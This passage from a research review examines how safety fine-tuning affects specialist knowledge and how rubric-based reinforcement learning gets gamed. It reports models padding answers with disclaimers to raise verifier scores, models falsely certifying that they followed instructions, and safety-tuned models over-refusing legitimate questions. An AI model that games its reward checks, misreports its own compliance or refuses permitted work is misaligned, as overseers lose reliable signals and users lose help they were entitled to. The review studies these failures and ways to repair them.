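In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) also compare models by size, but for a different intervention. They fine-tuned models on ordinary tasks and then applied SafeLoRA, which adjusts the weight changes to preserve the original model's safety. With the safest settings, Llama-3.2-1B lost more accuracy than Llama-3.1-8B on three of four tasks, including 9.1 points against 6.3 on science questions. On the fourth, school maths, the small model lost 4.7 points and the large one lost 18.7. The results by size from Harmon and colleagues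 on forgetting, and from Zhang and colleagues on empty reasoning, are just as mixed.

### How limited capacity could matter

In the simple model of memory that Kaplan and colleagues used, learning one fact disturbs another in proportion to the overlap between their internal vectors. Two random vectors with $d$ entries have a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.022 for 2,048 entries and 0.016 for 4,096, so unrelated facts should interfere slightly more in a narrower model. But both figures are much smaller than the cosines of 0.45 to 0.71 they measured between invented and real place names. This effect alone is unlikely to make interference much worse in a narrower model.

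Safety training more easily overturns a right answer that scores only slightly above its closest rival. Suppose the right answer to one question leads by a score of 2, and the right answer to another leads by only 0.2. If safety training moves both gaps by 0.3 in the rival's favour, only the second answer changes. Such narrow leads are probably more common in small models, and in any model's answers about a specialised field. But Calderon and colleagues' results show that a small model also has fewer facts that training could make it get wrong.

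Kaplan and colleagues' test with random identifiers is evidence against the idea that models run out of capacity, because a safety dataset of a few thousand answers takes up far less capacity than the million places their model memorised.

Capacity may instead limit how well a small model learns to reason about safety. Shi and colleagues tried several models as teachers for Qwen2.5-1.5B and found that smaller reasoning models taught it better than larger ones. They suggest that the larger models' reasoning was too complex for the student. But a 7-billion-parameter teacher was too weak, because it sometimes wrote harmful answers, and the student learned less from it even after filtering. These comparisons measured safety, not knowledge, so they don't show that learning to reason displaced any facts.

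A proper test would train five or six sizes of one model family on the same safety data, stopping when each model reached the same refusal rate. Otherwise, one model might lose less accuracy only because training had changed it less. The researchers would test each model only on questions it had answered correctly before training, grouped by how reliably it had answered them. They would also train a second copy of each model on the same amount of harmless data. If small models lost more accuracy than large ones in every group, and more than their own copies trained on harmless data, limited capacity would be a good explanation. If the difference between sizes disappeared within each group, the cause would be that small models recall more of their facts unreliably.

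### Safety training within one field

Wu and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence on specialised fields. They trained Qwen2.5-7B separately for medicine, law and finance, using a professional code for each, such as the American Medical Association's principles of ethics. They then tested each trained model's knowledge of its field.

They compared SFT with their own method, PolicyAlign, which uses two copies of the same model. The teacher copy has the policy $C$ in its prompt, and the student copy does not. The student writes an answer $\hat{y}$ to a harmful request $x$, and training lowers

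$$\sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, C, \hat{y}_{<t})\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student's prediction for the next token and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the teacher's. The student learns to behave as if it had read the policy. Both the answers and the target predictions come from copies of the same model, so training gives it little reason to adopt another model's style.

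On MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams, accuracy fell from 58.9% to 46.0% after SFT, but only to 57.3% after PolicyAlign. On the standard test of 1,273 questions, the model gave 165 fewer correct answers after SFT and 21 fewer after PolicyAlign. The loss from SFT is far too large to be chance. It is also avoidable, because PolicyAlign trained the same model on the same medical policy and kept nearly all of its accuracy. PolicyAlign was at least as safe as SFT, reducing the average harm score on medical requests from 1.753 to 1.100 on a scale that starts at 1.

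The evidence from finance is weaker. Accuracy on FinanceBench fell from 42.00% to 35.33% after SFT and stayed at 42.00% after PolicyAlign. FinanceBench's public set has 150 questions, so the fall is ten answers and could be due to chance. The test also gives the model the relevant company documents, so it measures reading and calculation more than stored facts. Wu and colleagues report that SFT reduced accuracy on legal tasks too.

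These scores don't show whether the model lost its medical knowledge or stopped using it. In finance, SFT cut full compliance with harmless requests from 99.94% to 85.63%, so the model had become reluctant to answer. If the medical version became similarly reluctant, it may have declined some exam questions it could have answered. Briefly retraining the model on data without medical facts, then repeating MedQA, would help show which happened.

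The medical training lowered the model's MedQA score by 22%, while the general safety training lowered the same model's MMLU-Pro score by 11%. These results don't show that medicine is more vulnerable than general knowledge, because the two tests differ and the medical training ran for 100 steps instead of 50.

Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *You Snooze, You Lose*, cover more fields and models. They fine-tuned seven base models of 7 to 72 billion parameters in eight fields, including medicine, law, finance and chemistry. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, that people can share as a file and add to a model. An adapter trained only on specialist data doesn't teach a base model to refuse, so the researchers tried two ways of adding safety. One was to mix safety data into the training. The other was to pass the finished adapter through a second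 neural network, a translator, that rewrites its weights to resemble those of a safe adapter.

The table shows results, averaged over the seven models, for an aggressive translator, a mild one, and a combination that chooses how much of each to apply to each part of the adapter. Accuracy is measured on 160 specialist questions, 20 per field, and the change is relative to the adapter without safety training.

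| Version | Harmful answers | Average change in accuracy, points | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist data only | 67.1% | – | – |
| Safety data mixed in | 3.1% | −2.8 | −6.9 to +1.9 |
| Mild translator | 27.9% | −0.5 | −3.9 to +1.9 |
| Aggressive translator | 11.4% | −23.0 | −43.3 to −1.7 |
| Combined translator | 12.2% | −3.7 | −8.8 to 0.0 |

Mixing in safety data, the version closest to ordinary safety fine-tuning, lowered scores only slightly. The four models under 10 billion parameters lost 3.3 points on average, and the three larger ones lost 2.1. With so few questions, that difference is well within the margin of error.

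The aggressive translator did so much damage because it made the adapters for different fields nearly identical. The average cosine similarity between them was 0.034 before any safety step, 0.085 when the training included safety data, and 0.083 after the mild translator, but 0.909 after the aggressive one. The aggressive translator moved every field's adapter towards the same generic safe adapter, erasing most of what made a legal adapter different from a medical one.

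Arazzi and colleagues report that with Qwen2.5-7B, the aggressive translator's knowledge score dropped sharply in law and finance. The mild translator kept nearly all of the knowledge but blocked fewer harmful answers. The drop may partly reflect a change of style, because one of their measures of retained knowledge is how similar the new answers are to the specialist's old ones, and the aggressive translator replaced the specialist's tone with that of a general assistant. When a judge checked this model's answers against reference answers, average accuracy across the eight fields had fallen by only 1.7 points. If accuracy had fallen severely in law and finance, it would have had to rise in other fields to produce that average.

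In other models the loss of accuracy was real, reaching 43.3 points in Mistral-7B. The researchers attribute these losses to over-refusal rather than false statements. If they are right, the models may have kept much of their knowledge.

The mild translator's failures depended on the field. It often answered harmful legal questions with irrelevant passages of statute instead of refusing, though these were little help to anyone planning a crime. In chemistry it refused only 40% of harmful questions and gave real answers to some of those about synthesis. Dangerous and legitimate chemistry draw on the same knowledge, so a small change to the weights can't easily block only the dangerous uses.

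### Can a general model correct a specialist?

Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, argue that this overlap between safety and knowledge limits what a general model can do for a specialised one. They study guidance at the time of use, where a well-behaved general model influences a specialist's output without retraining it. They call a position in the answer "domain-hard" when the general model $g$ gives the specialist $b$'s preferred next token $w^*$ a much lower probability than the specialist does:

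$$P_g(w^* \mid x_{<t}) \ll P_b(w^* \mid x_{<t})$$

They assume that a specialist model needs its knowledge both to answer correctly and to judge what is dangerous in its field. The general model lacks that knowledge, so at a domain-hard position it can't distinguish an unsafe answer, which applies correct knowledge to a harmful request, from an incorrect one, such as a well-meant refusal with a factual error. Any correction it makes could reduce both safety and accuracy.

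The painkiller example shows why this is plausible. A limit of eight tablets a day is right for some medicines and an overdose for others. A general model that lacks information about the medicine can't determine whether eight is a safe limit, and may rate the answer with more warnings higher.

The assumptions are too strong, though. The inequality shows that the two models' predictions differ, but not that the general model lacks the relevant knowledge. It might have learned the fact but assign higher probability to different wording, or the specialist might be wrong. General models also contain a good deal of specialised knowledge, as Qwen2.5-7B's 58.9% on MedQA shows. And many safety judgements need no expertise, such as recognising what is wrong with a request for an undetectable way to poison a relative.

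Some of the paper's evidence suggests a simpler cause than missing knowledge. When Qwen3-8B guided the mathematics model Mathstral-7B token by token, accuracy on school maths fell from 79.0% to 27.7%, but 84.8% of the wrong outputs contained the right answer. The guidance had stopped Mathstral from ending its response, and the extra text obscured the answer. When Llama-3.1-8B was the guide, it interfered with the end of the response just as often, but accuracy fell only to 76.1%. Ending a response at the right point is closer to form than to substance, although Gan and colleagues treat it as part of the specialist model's expertise.

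CREST, the paper's own method, adjusts the specialist's internal state instead of its token probabilities, and only when a detector built from the specialist's internal states flags the start of the answer. With Llama-3.1-8B as the guide, the share of insecure code from a coding model fell from 18% to 14%, and scores on coding, mathematics and medical tests changed by no more than one percentage point. This suggests that a general model can improve a specialist's safety with almost no loss of accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the stronger form of the paper's argument.

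But the detector is designed to leave harmless questions alone, so the unchanged scores are little evidence of what the guidance does when it is active. When the researchers lowered the detector's threshold so that it intervened more often, the share of coding problems solved fell from about 23% to 5%. The argument is therefore strongest as a warning against applying general guidance everywhere.

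The same difficulty could arise in training on a general model's answers. A general model that writes the safety answers for a specialised field, or scores medical answers against a rubric, may favour a cautious answer with the wrong dose over a plain answer with the right one. Gan and colleagues don't discuss this kind of training, and no experiment in their paper tests this possibility.

### Missing information in medical answers

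In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found almost no disclaimers or referrals in medical models' answers to ordinary health questions. Both should be common if safety training had taught the models to deflect. They wrote 60 low-risk questions, on subjects such as the age limits for the HPV vaccine, and varied the wording to make 4,320 prompts in English and Chinese. A judge model scored each answer from 1 (best) to 5 for deflection, disclaimers, missing information, completeness and usefulness for deciding what to do next.

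All five general models averaged between 1.000 and 1.002 for both deflection and disclaimers. Human annotators checked 230 answers, agreed with the judge on every one of these scores, and found no factual errors. Information was missing much more often, with average scores from 2.16 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 2.95 for Llama 3.3 70B. For example, an answer about rabies vaccination might be true but omit the conditions under which a person can wait and observe the animal for ten days.

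Models omitted slightly more when the wording suggested that the person knew little about medicine. The average difference was 0.117 points on the five-point scale, much smaller than the differences between models. Xu and colleagues hypothesise that models may simplify the content along with the language.

Of the two medical models tested, Med42-8B left out a severe amount of information in 34.7% of its answers, compared with 7.9% for HuatuoGPT-3-32B. The models differ in developer and training as well as size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. Neither model deflected much or relied heavily on disclaimers.

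These findings are compatible with the PsychoSafe results, in which a fine-tuned model gave generic crisis responses to people who needed something else. Xu and colleagues left out self-harm, harm to others and acute crises, the subjects most likely to trigger a safety template. Their study shows that counting disclaimers is a poor way to find weak answers to routine health questions.

*CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) found that some medical models often answered when they should have abstained, which is the opposite of deflection. It tests 13 models on health questions in 15 languages. One part gives the models misleading multiple-choice questions, tells them to abstain if they are unsure, and measures how often they do so instead of choosing a wrong answer. In Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali, three medical models scored 40 to 42%, while three small general models scored 71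 to 91%.

Phi-4-mini, which had the 91% score, was also the least accurate of the 13 models on the misleading questions themselves. It had learned when to express doubt much better than it had learned medicine, so a high abstention score is not evidence of medical knowledge.

MIRA and CLINIC both test finished models, which have been through pretraining, instruction tuning, safety training and sometimes medical training. Any of these stages could have caused the omissions or the overconfidence. To attribute these problems to safety training, researchers would need to give the same questions to copies of one model saved just before and just after that stage.

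### Why safety scores for small models are unreliable

Comparisons of safety and accuracy depend on safety scores, which can fail when a model writes incoherent text. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets, then gave them 1,840 unsafe prompts. Two of the datasets teach a model to answer with a single letter or with yes or no, and some models trained on them answered the unsafe prompts the same way.

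In the most accurate version of Qwen3-4B trained on multiple-choice science questions, the measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. Much of that rise probably reflects errors by the judge model, Llama Guard, which marked many single-letter replies as unsafe even though a lone letter can't help anyone commit a crime. Marking these replies as safe would be more accurate but could also mislead, because a model that had lost the ability to write sentences would then score very well on safety.

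The choice of judge can also determine whether a small model appears to become safer or less safe during fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on Alpaca's general instructions and scored it after each of five passes through the data. By the end, Llama Guard, which detects harmful content, flagged fewer answers as harmful, but a second judge, which checks whether the model complied with the request, counted more compliant answers. Both could be right if the model increasingly attempted harmful tasks but did them badly, or if it gave harmless answers instead of refusing. The two scores agreed more closely for larger models, possibly because their answers were more coherent.

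Judges can also give too much weight to an answer's opening. Gan and colleagues scored 466 answers from MedGemma-1.5-4B, a small medical model, with CREST applied. When they removed the first few words of each answer, the safety score fell from 0.99 to 0.96. The judge now rated 24 answers less safe than the original model's, compared with three when it was given the full text. In 17 of the 24, the missing words were a clause such as "As a medical assistant, I can't", and the rest was equivalent to an answer the judge had accepted. The 0.03 drop is about as large as some of the differences between the methods they compared.

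Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity alongside safety. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model, in their case GPT-2, predicts a text, and incoherent text usually scores high. This check would catch the single-letter replies. It would probably miss a fluent stock answer with a wrong dose, because familiar wording has low perplexity whether or not the number is correct.

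## Rubrics that reward the template, and how to repair them

A judge that gives too much weight to an answer's opening words produces a misleading test result. If its score is also the training reward, the model learns to write more of those words. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem, called reward hacking. Developers can't directly measure what they want from an answer, so they train on a substitute score, and a model can raise that score while its answers get worse. Most commonly, the model exploits surface features such as length, politeness and formatting.

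*Constitutional AI* (2022) describes an early example from safety training. Researchers at Anthropic trained an assistant on another model's judgements of how well answers followed a set of written principles, partly to eliminate evasive answers. But when they trained the assistant for too long, it began adding stock comforting phrases to its answers to harmful prompts.

OpenAI later rewarded some features of form on purpose. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) lists short statements that a grader model checks against each answer. A flat refusal had to contain a short apology. For subjects such as self-harm, OpenAI required a gentler refusal, with an apology that acknowledged the person's emotional state. According to The Decoder, OpenAI fitted a linear model that turned the grader's scores into one number, which it combined with a separate reward.

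Scoring a short refusal on its manners does little harm because it contains few facts to get wrong, but scoring advice that way can do more. PsychoSafe's combined score, half of which came from refusing and referring, rose while the answers became less relevant. OpenAI has since moved towards judging whether the output is safe instead of training models to either comply or refuse (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*).

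### How a checklist becomes a reward

In current rubric training, each prompt has its own list of criteria, and each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$. A judge model, the verifier, decides whether the answer meets each one ($g_k = 1$) or not ($g_k = 0$). The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose a developer writes a rubric for the fictional painkiller with a limit of four tablets a day. It gives 5 points for the correct dose, 3 for advice to see a doctor, 3 for a liver warning, 2 for a warning about other products that contain the drug, and 1 for headings. An answer with only the correct dose and the liver warning scores 8/14, or 0.57, while one that gives the limit as eight tablets but meets all the other criteria scores 9/14, or 0.64. The answer that would cause an overdose scores higher even though the dose has the largest weight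 of any criterion.

Training can widen this gap because some criteria are easier to meet than others. Suppose the model gives the correct dose half the time and recommends seeing a doctor a fifth of the time. Always recommending a doctor would add 0.17 to its average reward, while raising its accuracy on the dose from 50% to 60% would add only 0.04. The model can recommend a doctor with one stock sentence, but it may not know the correct dose. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) makes this argument about rubric rewards in general.

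The usual RL algorithm adds a further difficulty. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), used in most of the experiments below, samples several answers to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If every answer in the group has the wrong dose, the dose criterion lowers all the scores equally, so the model learns only from the other criteria.

### Training with a weak and a strong verifier

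In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (May 2026) measured how much of a model's apparent improvement came from the verifier's mistakes. Using rubrics from the public RubricHub collection, they trained the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B.

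A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of the medical criteria and 75.8% of the science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both fields.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit. They then calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

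$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{c \in B_t} w_c}{\sum_{c \in A_t} w_c}$$

Here $A_t$ is the set of criteria, across all prompts, that the verifier newly credits at step $t$, and $B_t$ is the subset that the whole panel rejects. The researchers call $E_t$ the exploitation rate. With the weak verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

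A rising rate alone doesn't prove that the model was learning to exploit the verifier, because the model might have run out of real improvements while the verifier kept making random errors. But the weak verifier's reward kept rising after the panel's levelled off, so the false credits were accumulating.

Larger models had the same problem. When the researchers trained versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters on the medical prompts with the weak verifier, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. The larger models earned higher scores from the panel, but a similar share of their new credits was false.

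HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, provided a separate check. With the weak verifier, the medical model's score on a sample of 1,000 conversations rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong verifier, it reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. A different model graded these answers, so the late decline is unlikely to be an artifact of the panel's grading.

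Mahmoud and colleagues had language models sort 53,447 false credits, which fell into three groups of similar size:

- **Partly met criteria (36.0%).** The criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. For example, a verifier might accept an answer that gives the daily limit when the criterion also requires the minimum gap between doses.
- **Implied content (34.6%).** The verifier credited something that the answer never stated, such as a liver warning inferred from "some people should take less".
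- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The answer covered the right subject without making the required claim. A verifier looking for a limit of four tablets might accept any sentence about a daily limit.

The last mistake would raise the overdose answer's score from 9/14 to a perfect score. The weak verifier gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the kinds of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions. Better verifiers therefore seem to make the same kinds of mistake less often.

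### A cheaper sign that training has gone on too long

Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a measure that needs no outside judge, the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric into the model's own system prompt and sampled ten answers to each question. They then measured how probable the model found each answer $o$ with the rubric in the prompt ($\ell^{\text{cond}}$) and without it ($\ell^{\text{prompt}}$), using the average log-probability per token:

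$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o) - \ell^{\text{cond}}(o)\right]$$

The gap is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the model learns to write the way it would if it could see the rubric. In all four runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the gap peaked within 100 steps of that reward's peak. The weak verifier's reward peaked at or near the end of training, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop.

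The untrained medical model scored 0.75 with the panel when its prompt included the rubric, while the model trained with the weak verifier never passed 0.38 without the rubric. Many criteria state the required facts, which a model can copy from the prompt, so the difference doesn't show that the untrained model could already produce the answers without the rubric.

The gap also can't reveal a fault in the rubric. It is the difference between the model's ordinary answers and answers written to satisfy that rubric, so it would narrow even if the rubric rewarded the wrong things.

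### When the rubric itself is the problem

A verifier can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model from the strong-verifier run with the original model on 500 prompts. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged without rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubrics:

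| Rating without a rubric | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

On the factual correctness scale, a score of 5 means one or two wrong claims and a 3 means three or four. A fall of 0.85 is therefore roughly one extra error per answer.

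To explain the result, the researchers sorted 12,956 rubric items by what they ask for. Presence-based criteria, which an answer meets by containing something, made up 90.2% of the weight and are in the first five rows of the next table. The other two rows list criteria that an answer meets by leaving out something unwanted.

| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after |
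|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style or layout | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Keeping something out | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| No errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The model learned to include the safety disclaimers on the checklist, and these improved more than anything else. But judges without the checklist rated its answers slightly less safe than before.

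The 90.2% figure overstates how much of the rubric rewards form. Half of the weight is for specific statements that require knowledge, such as a correct dose. Only disclaimers and style, about a fifth of the weight, are clearly form. The trained model also made more of the required statements, so some of its improvement was in substance. But the rubric did little to discourage false statements alongside the true ones.

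Answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters on average. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence-based criteria made more claims and more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed (a correlation of −0.008). The trained model seems to make more errors mainly because it makes more claims. Readers are still more likely to encounter an error. If 5% of claims are false and the errors are independent, an answer with ten claims has a 40% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with thirty has a 79% chance.

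The preference for the original model may partly reflect the judges' instructions. Judges working without a rubric had to pay special attention to factual errors and score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. This is sensible for medical advice, but it favours the original model's shorter answers. The trained model, however, met the "no errors" criteria slightly more often.

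The same trained model's ratings also fell less on HealthBench's prompts, by 0.42 for factuality and 0.24 overall. Mahmoud and colleagues consider this consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which presence-based criteria hold 76.1% of the weight. But the model never trained on those rubrics, so their balance can't explain the smaller drop. The prompts may instead have been less likely to draw out long answers.

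All the judges were language models. Their grades on single criteria matched those of medical and science experts about as well as human graders match each other, but that check didn't cover preferences between whole answers. The researchers trained each configuration once, and they call their explanation correlational because they didn't retrain the model with a different balance of criteria. Their results show that a rubric can teach disclaimers without making answers safer or more accurate, but because they studied general medical and scientific answering, the results don't show how often this happens in safety fine-tuning.

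### Models that certify their own compliance

A model can also earn credit by saying that it has done what the user asked. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B with several rubric-based rewards and tested it on the 541 prompts of IFEval, an instruction-following test. After training with one of these rewards, Rubric-ARM-8B, the model explicitly claimed to have met the instructions in 56 answers, up from one before training. In total, 133 answers ended with a summary or self-assessment, up from 10.

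The claims were often untrue. The model followed every instruction on 63.4% of prompts, down from 72.1%. Yet its score on Arena-Hard, where a judge compares whole answers, rose by 9.1 points. The gain shrank to 2.5 points when the scoring adjusted for style.

A more lenient version of IFEval also accepts an answer if it passes without its first line, its last line or its bold and italic formatting. On this version, the trained model scored 75.4% and the original 74.5%. So the main part of the trained model's answers followed instructions as well as before, and the headings and closing remarks it had learned to add caused the failures.

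Not every rubric reward had this effect. With Rubric-RM-8B, which also judges by reading alone, only one IFEval answer claimed compliance.

### Making criteria hold together

One repair is to stop a model from making up for a missing essential with easy extras. ProRubric, the method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of its criteria. The group's weight is the sum of its members' weights. In the painkiller example, the result depends on which criteria go together:

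| Scoring | Correct dose and liver warning | Wrong dose, everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Each criterion separately | 8/14 | 9/14 |
| Dose and liver warning as one group | 8/14 | 6/14 |
| Dose, liver warning and other products as one group | 0/14 | 4/14 |

Grouping the dose with the liver warning ranks the two answers correctly. It also changes how much the model gains from an easy addition like the liver warning, whose contribution to the average reward becomes proportional to the probability that the dose is correct, if the two criteria are met independently. But adding the warning about other products to the same group reverses the ranking again, because the better answer then gets no credit for its correct dose.

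The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the model's score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is its score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. A language model graded both, and each result for a trained model is an average of three runs.

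| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria scored separately | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Criteria scored separately, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Whole checklist given one score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |

Training a model by scoring each criterion separately raised coverage but more than halved appropriateness. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the model trained this way replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both physicians' criteria. ProRubric's reply was half as long and met both. Length alone doesn't explain the difference, because answers that were 42% shorter on average were hardly more appropriate.

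The faulty incentive was visible before training. The researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scored them again with the verifier. With separate criteria, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as harmless rewording changed it.

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to what rubrics leave out, whereas this paper attributes it to how the scores are added up. The evidence supports both explanations. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness in medicine, so how scores are added up clearly matters. In science, however, scoring the original criteria together recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric, which also rewrites them.

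Strict grouping is not essential either, since partial credit within each group and a single score for the whole checklist both worked about as well. In all of these methods, no criterion earns points entirely on its own.

Even with ProRubric, the trained model's appropriateness score stayed 17 points below the original model's. The reward still adds up the groups' scores, so the model can raise its reward by writing more. Its answers averaged about 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training.

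SFT on example answers from the same collection produced the most appropriate answers, scoring 66.3 on this measure. But SFT lowered accuracy on the medical exam test MedQA from 65.2% to 59.5%, while ProRubric left it at 65.1%.

### Penalties for known faults

A rubric can also penalize faults. Suppose the painkiller rubric gains a criterion with a weight of −5 for stating a dose above the limit. In Mahmoud and colleagues' version of the formula, an answer that avoids this fault gets 5 points, and the total available becomes 19. The answer with the correct dose and liver warning then scores 13/19, and the overdose answer scores 9/19.

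But an answer that gives all the warnings and no dose scores 14/19, the highest of the three. It avoids the penalty by leaving out the information the person asked for. A rubric that penalises wrong doses can therefore teach deflection unless it penalises missing doses more. Grouping handles this case better, since an answer without a dose can't earn the points for the group that includes the dose.

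ProRubric adds a penalty that extra material can't offset. Each group ends with a failure clause that cancels the whole group's credit if the answer, for example, delays urgent care. Editing answers to recommend a needless high-risk test raised the ordinary reward by 0.3 points but lowered ProRubric's by 5.8. Removing the failure clauses reduced appropriateness only from 36.8 to 34.5, which is within the variation between runs, so their benefit in training is less certain than their effect on the reward.

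Someone also has to think of each fault in advance. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier method, RIFL, which adds a fixed set of penalties for known failures, and they note that writing these penalties takes extra work. A short list of faults may have too little weight to matter. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, criteria for leaving something out of the answer had 5% of the weight, and the model met them less often after training.

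### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues' method leaves the rubric unchanged but randomly omits some of its criteria from scoring at each training step. It omits the same criteria for all answers to the same prompt, so their scores remain comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time.

If each criterion has a probability $f$ of being dropped, every answer's average lead over its group shrinks by the same factor, $1-f$, and GRPO's scaling cancels this out. What changes is the noise. If an answer beats its group's average on criterion $k$ by $\delta_k$, the variance of its lead is

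$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

Suppose one answer leads its group by 3 points on a single criterion, while another leads by 1 point on each of three criteria. With dropout at $f = 0.5$, both lead by 1.5 points on average, but the standard deviation is 1.5 for the lead on one criterion and 0.87 for the lead spread over three. Dropout should therefore make the model slower to learn tricks that satisfy only one criterion. The researchers present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

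They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, check the answers every 20 steps. In the 8-billion-parameter medical run without dropout, the stronger judge's score on HealthBench-Hard peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the verifier's score kept rising. Between steps 400 and 600, the stronger judge's score averaged 28.2% without dropout and 30.1% with dropout, which ignored about half of the criteria during training. On a science benchmark, the averages were 50.4% without dropout and 57.4% with it.

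Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with it. The peaks were similar, so a developer who could afford the stronger judge might do as well by stopping training near the peak. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse medical result than dropping none, possibly because too few criteria remained to cover the question.

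Rubrics often contain overlapping criteria, which makes dropping criteria at random less effective. If three criteria all reward recommending a doctor and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues also tried dropping similar criteria as a block, which further improved the scores given by the stronger judge in both fields and at every model size.

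Dropout would not repair the painkiller rubric. The overdose answer leads 9 points to 8, and dropping criteria at random preserves that lead on average. The correct dose is also the most heavily weighted criterion, so dropout adds more noise to its signal than to any other criterion's. Dropout is better suited to long rubrics with many interchangeable criteria than to questions that depend on one fact.

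### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, RubricArmor, that looks for a rubric's weaknesses before any model trains on it. One model writes a bad answer that still gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms that the answer has a serious fault. Another model then revises the rubric so that the answer loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the revision keeps the useful criteria. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

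In one of their examples, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places the city in Asia. The original rubric checked only the name, so the answer got full marks. The revised rubric also checks the continent.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. RubricArmor's rubrics scored the better answer higher 77.09% of the time, compared with 73.97% for the best competing method and 70.11% for rubrics that a model wrote in a single attempt. The average number of criteria hardly grew, from 4.36 to 4.66 on one benchmark, so the gain came from better criteria, not just longer lists. When the researchers trained three chat models on these rubrics, RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. A model judged those comparisons on general chat benchmarks, so they are weak evidence about factual accuracy in specialised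 fields.

Confirming each fault with a real answer mattered. When the attacking model only described possible faults, accuracy was 71.69%, not much better than with no attack. The full process needs many model calls for each rubric, and the judge that confirms the faults can make mistakes that end up in the revised criteria.

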